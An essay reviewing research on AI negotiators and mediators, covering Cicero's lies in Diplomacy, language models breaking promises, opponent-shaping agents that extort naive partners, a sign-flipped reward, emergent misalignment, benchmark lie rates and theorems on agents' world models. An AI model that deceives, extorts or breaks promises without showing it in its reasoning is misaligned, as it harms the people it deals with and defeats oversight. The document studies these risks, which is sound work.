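In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the published game records and called Cicero "an expert liar". They objected to the claim that it was largely honest, and to a statement by Mike Lewis, one of its makers, that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it planned the attack before it made the promise to England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to betray it first. When a technical fault took Cicero offline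 for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Bakhtin and colleagues had already conceded part of this criticism, reporting in their paper that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans. In a small test, the filter meant to catch such messages caught 65% of them. Bakhtin and colleagues also say that Cicero models conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves, and doesn't model how its messages will affect a relationship over the game. This makes a long-planned plot against England less likely than Park and colleagues suggest. A language model trained on millions of messages from human players could reassure a victim simply because people often do. Cicero's mention of a girlfriend probably also came from imitating people, because the planner controls what Cicero says about its moves but not its small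 talk.

This defence doesn't help England much. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, which doesn't require an intention to deceive. They also count a commitment as honest only if Cicero later upholds it, while the makers' method is only meant to match each message to Cicero's plan at the time. A party to a mediation would care about the stricter standard.

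The examples don't show how often Cicero did this. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games between Cicero and people who knew they might be playing a program, and Cicero won 20. The researchers used software to translate messages into moves, then checked whether the sender made those moves.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Attempts at persuasion that worked |
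|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure Cicero was more honest than the people it played, and less persuasive. But people suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. Their suspicions aren't good evidence of whether it lied, since they identified only five of the lies that other people told them.

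Only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also can't detect a player who agrees to an alliance and then breaks it, because an alliance isn't a specific move. Park and colleagues' best examples are mostly of this broader kind, so the low rates don't refute them. Together, the two studies suggest that Cicero rarely lied about its next move but was still an unreliable ally.

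Cicero's conversational skill seems to have contributed little to its victories. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful type of message was worth only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 supply centres. Kramár's negotiators gained far more from communication, probably because their contracts were binding and specified every move. Removing deceptive language from a program like Cicero would therefore preserve most of its strength, which comes from its planner.

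Cicero's model for estimating how good a position is for each player helped it find advantageous attacks. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the same model to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive, which helps a potential victim anticipate an attack.

### Language models at the same table

Language models can now play Diplomacy without being trained for it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. They had models play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model with 24 billion parameters.

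They counted the promises each of four models broke over eight games. One copy of GPT-4o found the promises in France's messages, and another compared them with France's next moves. The table gives the share of promises each model broke.

| Model | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
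| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom. Incompetence may explain part of this pattern, because a promise to support a unit requires a correct order, which the models were bad at writing, while a promise not to interfere requires no action. The study's judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The researchers checked the judging by running GPT-4o again with different settings, which shows that it was fairly consistent but not that it was right. The rates of broken promises also can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages.

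A separate test gives clearer evidence about deception. The researchers set up a position in which six copies of Mistral-Small all considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over using a particular method. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey worked about as often as the best of these methods and changed the recipients' attitudes more than twice as much. The recipients were all copies of one fairly weak model, so stronger models may be harder to fool.

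The models' aggression depended heavily on the prompt, whereas changing the behavior of Kramár's programs required editing their code. With simple instructions, Mistral-Small kept its units in place in 58.9% of its orders. When the researchers told it that such orders never win and that its units were "conquistadors", the figure fell to 24.1%. With the same prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten instead of three. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier work in which prompts alone turned language models from cooperative negotiators into adversarial ones.

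Good relationships may also restrain a model. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with the other players even as its army grew, and scored about the same as Kimi K2, whose relations with them were worse. When the researchers switched off communication, o3 beat Kimi K2 by a clear margin. They suggest that o3 had been reluctant to attack players it was on good terms with. That would be encouraging for mediation, but nobody designed the restraint, and it is hard to know what would remove it.

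In March 2025, *SPIN-Bench* found that only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal single-player version of Diplomacy. By August, Duffy and colleagues had got much smaller models to complete full games, largely by describing the board better. The March result was therefore poor evidence that a model lacked the knowledge for adversarial search, because the test was badly presented.

Newer models still break promises in simpler games. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine frontier models announce a move publicly in one-shot games and then choose in private. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. Some of these departures were selfish, but others left everyone better off or helped the group while leaving the model worse off. Most of the models usually broke their promises without any sign in their written reasoning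 that they knew they were doing so. A supervisor who read a mediator's reasoning to check its honesty could therefore miss a broken promise.

### How much a game about winning can show

The most striking result for mediation in Kramár's experiments is how little had to change for a program to break its deals, but this depended on what the networks had already learned. Reinforcement learning had taught them to win a game in which one player's victory is everyone else's defeat. The value network therefore estimated each player's prospects separately, and the policy network already included attacks among its likely moves. To break a contract, the program only had to stop excluding those attacks. The experiments can't show whether networks trained only on cooperative rewards would learn similar estimates and moves.

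The networks learned nothing about contracts, promises or trust from the silent game, which had none. The Conditional Deviator betrayed its partners using only general skill at the game and an accurate prediction that they would be honest. This suggests that keeping examples of broken agreements out of a bargaining program's training isn't enough to make it safe.

Other features of Diplomacy make the effects of betrayal unusually easy to calculate. The program knows the rules exactly, sees the whole board and can simulate the next turn repeatedly. A divorce mediator has no such simulator, so its predictions of how a spouse would react to a broken promise would be much rougher. Divorces also have no single winner, so a planner has less to gain by hurting one side. On the other hand, Diplomacy players expect betrayal and can retaliate, while people who confide in a mediator usually don't expect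 to be betrayed or to need to retaliate.

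## Negotiators trained on cooperative rewards

The Diplomacy experiments did not show what a program would learn from a cooperative reward alone. Some researchers have come closer to testing this by training copies of one negotiator with different rewards. They mostly wanted to build better negotiators, so the comparisons are partly a by-product.

### One haggler, three rewards

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that haggles with people over second-hand goods listed on Craigslist. One part reduces each incoming message to a simple move, such as "propose $150". A second part, the manager, picks the next move, and a third finds a sentence to express it among things people have said before.

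The manager first learned to imitate people, using 6,682 negotiations. The researchers then trained copies of it against a simulated partner for 5,000 dialogues each. One copy earned a reward for its own gain, another for fairness (a small difference between the two sides' gains), and a third for the number of messages. Every copy lost a point if the talks failed.

They measured gains on a scale that depends on the item. Suppose a television is listed at $275 and the buyer's private target is $192. The buyer scores 1 at $192, the seller scores 1 at $275, and both score 0 at the midpoint, $233.50. A sale at $225 therefore gives the buyer about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2.

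The program then negotiated with people:

| Reward after imitation | Program's average gain in a deal | Talks that ended in a deal | Messages per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.06 | 84% | 14.0 |
| own gain | 1.00 | 22% | 6.7 |
| fairness | −0.28 | 68% | 7.1 |
| length | 0.89 | 40% | 11.8 |

The copy trained for its own gain learned to name a price and refuse to change it. This worked in training because the simulated partner usually gave in after a few turns, but real people got annoyed and left. In a second game, about dividing a set of objects, a negotiator trained with the same reward averaged 3.3 points, while the one that only imitated people averaged 5.2.

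The third copy shows that a harmless reward can still produce a hard bargainer. It learned to prolong the talks by asking questions and delaying its offers, and it bargained almost as hard as the selfish copy, even though its reward didn't depend on money. It also failed at its own task of prolonging dialogues, since its conversations with people about Craigslist goods were shorter than the imitator's.

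Training for fairness didn't make the program fairer on the paper's measure, where 0 is perfectly fair. The fairness-trained copy scored −0.56 and the imitator −0.12. But the measure is crude. Every fairness score for the Craigslist task is exactly twice the size of the average gain, so He and colleagues seem to have calculated the scores from averages, in which deals unfair to the buyer cancel out deals unfair to the seller.

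### A dial from cooperation to competition

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, made the reward adjustable. Two players divide a pool of books, hats and balls, and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. If *X* is a player's own points and *Y* is its partner's, the reward is

$$X + \lambda Y$$

With λ = 1, each player is rewarded for the combined points of both, which is the welfare-maximising objective. With λ = 0, each is rewarded only for its own points, and with λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. Kramár's Sanctioning Agents used the same formula with a negative λ when punishing a traitor.

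In the trade between A and B, a designer who slightly misjudges λ, the weight on B's gain, can get a mediator that proposes a very different trade. Each extra X that A gives up lowers A's payoff by 45 and raises B's by 95, so a planner working for A gives up more X only if 95λ is greater than 45, or λ is above about 0.47. Just below that value, the planner proposes 1 X for 3 Y, A's favourite trade. Just above it, the planner proposes 3 X for 3 Y, B's favourite. The compromise of 2 X for 3 Y is never the single best choice.

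Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, play 500 games against itself for each reward. They trained the model on the dialogues with above-average scores and repeated this up to ten times. The highest possible average scores are 15 points in the cooperative game and 7.5 when λ = 0.

| Reward | Score against itself, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
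| own points (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

The model trained with λ = −1 learned to submit the share its partner should receive instead of its own. This worked with a copy of itself only because the copy made the same mistake. With people, the model failed to reach agreement in about 95% of preliminary games.

Most of the improvement in the other two versions came from learning to reach a deal at all. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a deal with a copy of itself in only 6.8% of games, often because it invented items or submitted a proposal that contradicted the conversation. After training, it reached a deal in 91.0% of cooperative games and 96.4% of selfish ones. When the researchers counted only games with people that ended in agreement, scores in the selfish version no longer rose with training. They conclude that the models learned the rules and how to stay consistent, but little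 about bargaining tactics.

Models trained on the cooperative reward wrote longer and longer messages and often told their partners exactly what each item was worth to them, while models trained on the selfish reward became terse. Sharing everything makes sense when both players are rewarded for their combined total, but with a selfish partner it would reveal the information that separation is meant to protect.

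### The test that is missing

Neither study tested how well a cooperatively trained negotiator could do if set to compete. Liao and colleagues tested each model only on the objective it was trained for. The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who scored every copy on every measure and reported a gain of −0.28 for the fairness-trained program. But that program was still acting on its fairness training, so its low gain is little evidence of what it could have won. No such test seems to exist for negotiators that use language.

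A good way to test whether cooperative training teaches adversarial skill would be to train one copy of a model on the cooperative reward, switch the reward to the copy's own points, and count how many more games it needs to match a copy trained selfishly from the start. If it needed about as many as an untrained model, the cooperative training would have left it with little adversarial skill.

Existing results suggest that retraining a cooperative negotiator to be selfish would take far fewer games than its original training. Liao's models mostly learned to follow the rules, keep track of the items and close a deal, all of which a selfish negotiator also needs. Selfish play also took little data to teach. Training GPT-3.5 on 300 successful games between people who were each playing for their own points raised its score against itself from 0.4 to 5.3, almost as high as after ten rounds of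 self-play.

### A negotiator that aims for an equal split

In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) built fairness into both the reward and the planning of a program that sells a used car. The seller can't accept less than $12,500 and the buyer can't pay more than $13,500. The program aims for the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the gain of the party that gains least. Here that is a price of $13,000.

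At each turn, GPT-3.5 suggests five sensible offers. A search looks a few moves ahead and picks an offer, using a neural network trained by self-play to estimate how good the resulting positions are. The program has to guess the buyer's limit from the conversation.

The reward is the smaller of the two sides' gains, minus the $100 that Shea and Yu assume each side would want before making a deal. If the seller gets less than the fair share, the reward is negative.

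| Price | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Reward for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13,200 | $700 | $300 | 200 |
| $13,000 | $500 | $500 | 400 |
| $12,900 | $400 | $600 | −300 |
| $12,600 | $100 | $900 | 0 |

Shea and Yu intend the program to seek a fair deal and, failing that, to prefer an unfair deal that favours itself over one that favours the buyer. But under their formula, once the price falls below the midpoint, the reward rises as the seller gives more away, so a sale at $12,600 scores better than one at $12,900. The program did well anyway, perhaps because its offers came from a language model that rarely suggests such concessions. Still, a party told only that the mediator "maximises fairness" would not guess that the rule could reward larger concessions.

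In 100 simulated sales to GPT-4, the program sold at an average price of $13,062, and more than half of the deals split the surplus equally. Shea and Yu score fairness from 0 for an equal split down to −1 when one side takes everything. Their program scored −0.12, while GPT-4 as the seller scored −0.57.

Thirty people then haggled with each program. GPT-4 sold at an average of $12,702 and the fairness-seeking program at $13,032, so the seller's share of the surplus rose from about 20% to 53%. In this test, the seller became fairer mostly because it stopped giving in. The comparison leaves out some conversations, including all those in which either program accepted a price below its limit.

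Shea and Yu acknowledge that other users could adapt their method to tactics that "bully and exploit people". They expect such tactics to backfire, citing research that hardball negotiators get worse results. The stubborn haggler in He's study fits this expectation, since it lost most of its deals, but a buyer who needs a car today can't walk away as easily.

The adjustment would only require retraining the network that scores positions, using the seller's own gain as the reward. GPT-3.5 could still suggest offers. Because the scoring network learns by self-play, retraining it would require no new human data.

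### Planning over how the other side learns

Everything so far treats the other party's behaviour as something to predict. If the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, the other party also learns, and a planner can try to influence what it learns. *LOQA* (2024) describes this approach, called opponent shaping, as steering the other agent throughout its learning process.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. An ordinary "naive" learner looks for the change in its strategy that would most improve its result if the other player stayed the same. A LOLA agent assumes that the other player is about to make such a change, and optimises

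$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' strategies, *V*₁ is the first player's expected result, and Δθ₂ is the second player's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, so the first player can choose a strategy that teaches the second player something useful. For example, if the first player punishes defection, the second player's next learning step will be towards cooperation.

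They tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3.

| Players | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two naive learners end up defecting, while two LOLA agents usually learn tit-for-tat, in which each cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, the LOLA agent does better, but the naive learner still does better than it would against another naive learner.

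Each agent here is rewarded only for its own points, and it cooperates because the other agent can respond in kind. *COLA* (2022) notes that LOLA's reasoning is also inconsistent, because each agent assumes its opponent is naive even when the opponent is another LOLA agent. The paper calls this behaviour "arrogant".

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) worked out more precisely when such agents exploit and when they cooperate. The original LOLA needs to see the other player's internal parameters, but their agents don't. Each agent keeps a long record covering many games, from which it can detect how the other player changes. Training also credits each move with its effect on the other player's later games, because a naive learner updates its strategy after a batch of games and uses the new strategy in all the later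 ones.

Against naive learners, these agents discovered extortion, similar to a family of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Suppose that cooperation gives both players 1, defection gives both 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. An extortioner could play as follows:

| What happened last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
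| both cooperated | 80% |
| only the extortioner cooperated | 30% |
| only the other player cooperated | 50% |
| both defected | 0% |

Over a long game, the extortioner's average is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. If the other player always cooperates, it averages 0.43 and the extortioner averages 1.29. If it always defects, both average 0. A learner trained only to maximize its own average will therefore learn to cooperate and receive a quarter of the total.

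Two extortioners who meet can't each get three times as much as the other, so both get nothing. That gives each a reason to change, and Meulemans and colleagues found that when two learning-aware agents trained against each other, their extortionate strategies turned into cooperative ones. Agents that trained with a mixture of naive and learning-aware partners learned to extort the naive ones and cooperate with the learning-aware ones, without being told which kind they were facing.

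The same pattern appeared in a shared-orchard game where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. The learning-aware agents taught naive partners to clean more and attack less. When two learning-aware agents played together, they shared the work more fairly. The naive partners did better than they had with agents trained by older methods, so their results make the exploitation hard to notice.

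The learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection when they trained in a group without naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they planned over a few of the other player's learning steps. With the same reward but planning over 20 steps, the agents tried to extort each other and did badly.

A tester who paired an agent like this with copies of itself would see a fair and reliable partner. People who rarely negotiate and have little idea of how the program works are more like the naive learners, so a test of whether an AI mediator stays fair and reliable in use has to include weak partners as well as equals. But shaping requires repeated dealings, so a mediator has less scope for it in a single divorce than in disputes between the same landlord and tenants year after year.

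### When the objective turns

Researchers changed the reward deliberately in these experiments, but a reward can also change by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe an example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements, with a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model pursued whatever people rated worst.

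That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit texts very low scores, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

If such an error reversed a mediator's whole objective, a veto would limit the damage, because A and B would refuse trades that minimised their total gains. An error in one term would be more dangerous. If only the sign on B's gain changed, the mediator would maximise A's gain minus B's and propose 1 X for 3 Y. Both would accept this, and B would have no reason to suspect a fault.

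Training for one narrow task can also change how a model behaves in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the user in the examples asked for the same flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the wider change didn't appear. The model seems to have learned something about its own character from the intention implied by the examples, as well as a way of writing code.

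Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo such a change. This is reassuring for repairs, but it also means a little training can change a model's general behaviour for better or worse.

Neither study trained a model to bargain, so it is unclear whether training a mediator to save a company money on refunds would also make it less honest about other things. That possibility is a good reason to retest a mediator's general behaviour after any further training, however narrow.

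### Skill that comes before the training

Designers today usually start with a general language model, which can already bargain. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how well such models bargain, using exercises from a business school's negotiation course. They chose 13 models from 326 candidates, recorded more than 25,000 negotiations between models, and compared the results with those of MBA students.

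In one exercise, GPT-5 bought a property from students at the end of their course. Price was the only issue, so one side's gain was the other's loss. Across 68 completed negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average. It had a significant advantage even without the planning and tracking prompts that the researchers added in half of the negotiations. The students always played the seller, so it is unclear whether buyers had an easier job.

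The second exercise was a job offer negotiation with seven issues, and the students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation. They took 53.8% of the surplus, but the difference from an equal split wasn't statistically significant. Models can also be good at finding joint gains. In another job negotiation, two copies of GPT-5 captured 96.0% of the possible joint gains, compared with 87.4% for pairs of students and 80.0% for pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 copies.

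Many of the models lied. The benchmark measured lie rates of 11.3% for Grok 4, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23.3% when there were several issues to negotiate and 50.4% when there was only price. Models that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share of the surplus.

These models are older than the best available in October 2026, so the figures probably understate current skill. The benchmark tested finished models, so it doesn't show how much of their skill comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and how much comes from later training. Pretraining is a likely source, since the text includes a great deal of human haggling and advice on how to do it.

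Models have improved greatly since the earlier experiments. GPT-3.5 could hardly reach an agreement with itself until Liao and colleagues trained it, while GPT-4 scored 8.8 in the cooperative version and 4.3 in the selfish one without such training. Training a model like GPT-5 on a cooperative reward would affect which of its existing skills it uses. It might make the model reluctant to exploit people, but would be unlikely to remove its knowledge of how to do so.

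Even the older negotiators weren't trained from scratch. The fairness-trained program by He began by imitating people who were haggling for themselves, and Shea and Yu's took its offers from GPT-3.5. Testing whether a cooperative reward alone can keep a negotiator from learning adversarial search would require training one from scratch, without human bargaining in its data. That negotiator would probably be a much worse mediator, and a capable planner may have to learn enough about its world that the knowledge could serve other goals anyway.

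## A theorem on what a capable planner must know

The experiments with trained negotiators couldn't settle whether a cooperative reward keeps a program from learning what it would need to exploit people. A mathematical result gives some reason to doubt that it does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, called a world model, however its developers trained it. If the environment includes people, the world model includes a counterpart model.

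The proof concerns abstract agents and doesn't mention mediation. Everything below about mediators is an inference from it, and some of the steps are shaky.

### Environment, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues describe an environment by its possible states, the actions available to the agent, and the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For a mediator, a state might be "the tenant has explained her budget", an action "propose a rent of $1,500", and the next state "the tenant accepts". They assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

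A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, and its depth *n* is the number of steps. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The best possible agent has a δ of 0.

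Theorem 1 covers any agent that meets this standard for all goals up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1. An observer who knows only how the agent chooses can calculate an estimate of every probability in the environment, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 if *n* is 51 and at most 0.05 if *n* is 201. An unreliable agent must also know a lot if its goals are long enough. With a δ of 0.9, the error is at most 0.1 once *n* reaches 501.

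The guarantee is weak for rare events. If *P* is 0.01 and *n* is 51, the error can be as large as 0.02, so even a perfect agent may treat the event as impossible.

### Reading a probability off a choice

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a mediator can make the same offer ten times, and tenants accept it 70% of the time. The mediator meets its goal if it takes action *a* first and then gets at most *k* acceptances, or if it takes action *b* first and then gets more than *k*. Its first action therefore commits it to one of the bets.

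| *k* | Chance of at most *k* acceptances | Chance of more than *k* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than *k* |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than *k* |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most *k* |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most *k* |

A perfect agent switches bets when *k* reaches 7. The observer divides 7 by the ten attempts and gets 0.7, without having seen any tenant respond. An agent with a δ of 0.5 may choose a bet that is at least half as good as the better one, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be from 0.6 to 0.8. More attempts narrow this range, but each one adds two steps to the goal, so the bets in the table have a depth of 21.

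Any agent that places all these bets well must switch near the true probability, so its choices reveal that information however it is built. The proof uses only these bets, so an agent that failed at every other kind of goal would still reveal its environment.

### Agents that fail some goals completely

Real agents do well at many goals but fail others completely, which makes δ equal to 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. To test whether their method still works in this case, Richens and colleagues built agents for a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and all failed completely at some goals.

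The observer could still estimate the probabilities from the agents' choices. With bets of up to 50 attempts, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents became able to handle longer goals, as in the theorem.

The agents planned with a model that the researchers had built into them, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents without a model will develop one. The errors are also hard to interpret, because Richens and colleagues describe them as averages over all transitions, and most transitions in this environment never happen. Guessing zero for every transition would give an average error of only 0.05.

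### Looking one step ahead

Theorem 2 covers agents that Richens and colleagues call myopic, meaning they are good only at immediate outcomes. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so even if it always makes the best choice, its choices don't show how large any probability is. If tenants would accept three proposals 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, a myopic mediator would propose the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 9%, 5% and 2%.

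A mediator that makes one proposal per dispute may be such an agent if its only goal is to get a signature. But a mediator that aims to maximise welfare also has to weigh the size of a deal against the risk of refusal. In the trade between A and B, 3 X for 3 Y produces a total gain of 300 and 1 X for 3 Y produces 200. The larger deal is the better proposal only if its chance of acceptance is more than two-thirds of the smaller deal's. To choose well in many disputes with different gains, the mediator has to know the approximate ratio of the two chances, not just which is higher.

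Nayebi (2026) proves a closely related result in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. If an agent bets on whether an event will happen, its choices show only which outcome is more likely. If the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, an observer can vary those odds and estimate the event's probability from the agent's choices. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that makes no mistakes, the typical error of this estimate is at most 0.05. A single decision can therefore require a lot of knowledge if the stakes vary.

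Most of the mediators described so far do more than make one proposal. The Habermas Machine revises its statement after criticism, and Bergen and Kraus's system talks to each person for several minutes. Such a mediator has to plan several steps ahead, for example by asking about a budget before it proposes a rent. Theorem 2 also shows only that a myopic agent *need* not contain a model, so a language model that makes one proposal per dispute may still contain such a model.

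### One objective or many goals

The main theorem applies to a mediator only if the parties count as part of its environment, which is legitimate if they always respond in the same way to the same situation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalises this step. Once the behaviour of some agents in a shared environment is fixed, the others face an ordinary environment.

A mediator that serves many disputes then comes fairly close to the theorem's conditions. It might have to settle a refund quickly one day, and the next day find a rent agreement that lasts and prepare both sides for a meeting with a human mediator. But nobody has proved that doing well at such tasks requires as much knowledge as doing well at the bets. Richens and colleagues think that other sets of simple tasks probably would, and leave identifying them to future work.

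A mediator with a single fixed objective is much further from meeting the theorem's conditions. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer can learn about an environment from an agent that is optimal for one fixed reward. If the observer initially considers all environments equally likely, this amount is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. That is about 46 bits for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiment. A full description of such an environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities, so the agent's choices reveal very little of it.

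This favours giving a mediator one objective and training it on nothing else. It doesn't show that such a mediator holds little information, because a program's choices may not reveal everything it holds. The Nash planner in the first section made only one proposal, but it held both traders' exact values.

### Random choices and hidden facts

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state, but neither is true of a language model that talks to people. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

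For agents that choose at random, the result holds only if δ is below 0.5, because an agent that flipped a coin between the two bets would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is also larger. For an event probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0, it rises from 0.1 to about 0.18 with 25 attempts, and from 0.05 to about 0.07 with 100.

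Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Suppose tenants accept an offer 30% of the time, and the agent can bet on one acceptance or on several refusals in a row. Three refusals in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance, so a perfect agent bets on three refusals but not on four. Those two choices show that the probability of acceptance is between 0.28 and 0.32.

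The result for hidden states assumes that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent may not need to know the environment at all. In mediation, the hidden fact is usually what a party would settle for, while success usually means a signed agreement, which the mediator can observe. A mediator that is good at getting agreements signed therefore doesn't have to know any party's true limit.

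That is little protection, because exploiting a party requires knowing only how the party will respond. Nayebi's results also cover hidden states, and show that an agent that predicts its observations well must remember the differences that matter for those predictions. If a mediator has to distinguish tenants who will accept $1,650 from those who will refuse it, its memory must keep the two groups apart, even if it doesn't know why they differ.

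### Parties who change

People also learn, as A did when it began to misreport its values, and this breaks the assumption that the probabilities never change. Counting what a party has learned as part of the state, so that a tenant who knows the first offer is always high is in a different state from one who doesn't, would not solve the problem for a single tenant. The proof requires the agent to return to the same state and try again dozens of times, and the tenant can't unlearn what she knows. A mediator that meets thousands of tenants can try again with a similar person, but the theorem would then imply at most that it can predict kinds of people, and it might still be badly wrong about this tenant.

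Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that such adaptation requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in an unchanging environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. If two of them require different actions in the same visible state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them.

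In the trade, for example, the eager B and the lukewarm B hold the same goods but need different settlements, so a mediator that proposes the right trade to both must remember which one it is dealing with. But the result doesn't cover a party that changes because of the mediator's behaviour, since Yamin and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same throughout each episode.

### From a model to a plan against someone

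Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem proves that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent's choices contain the information, but the agent may be unable to apply it to a different goal. To use the model for adversarial search, someone has to add an objective that rewards one side's gain and a procedure that evaluates possible actions using the model's predictions. The objective is easy to add, and Kramár's Diplomacy programs already had such a procedure, so a betrayer could use their networks without further training.

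Searching well can be harder. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated robot arm had to stack three blocks. Its planner had a perfect simulator but could try only a limited number of actions, and it failed badly when it was wrong about which ones were worth trying. Similarly, a mediator with an excellent model of a tenant could miss the best way to exploit her.

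The model may also be accurate only for situations that arise in mediation. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that agents which can carry out a limited set of intentions must have a partial model covering the actions relevant to those intentions. Nayebi makes the same point in general terms, that no theorem can show an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A mediator trained only to propose fair settlements never has to predict how a tenant would respond to a threat, a false deadline or a lie about other applicants. If someone turned it against the tenant, it would have to learn these things first, unless it was built on a general language model that had already learned them from its training data.

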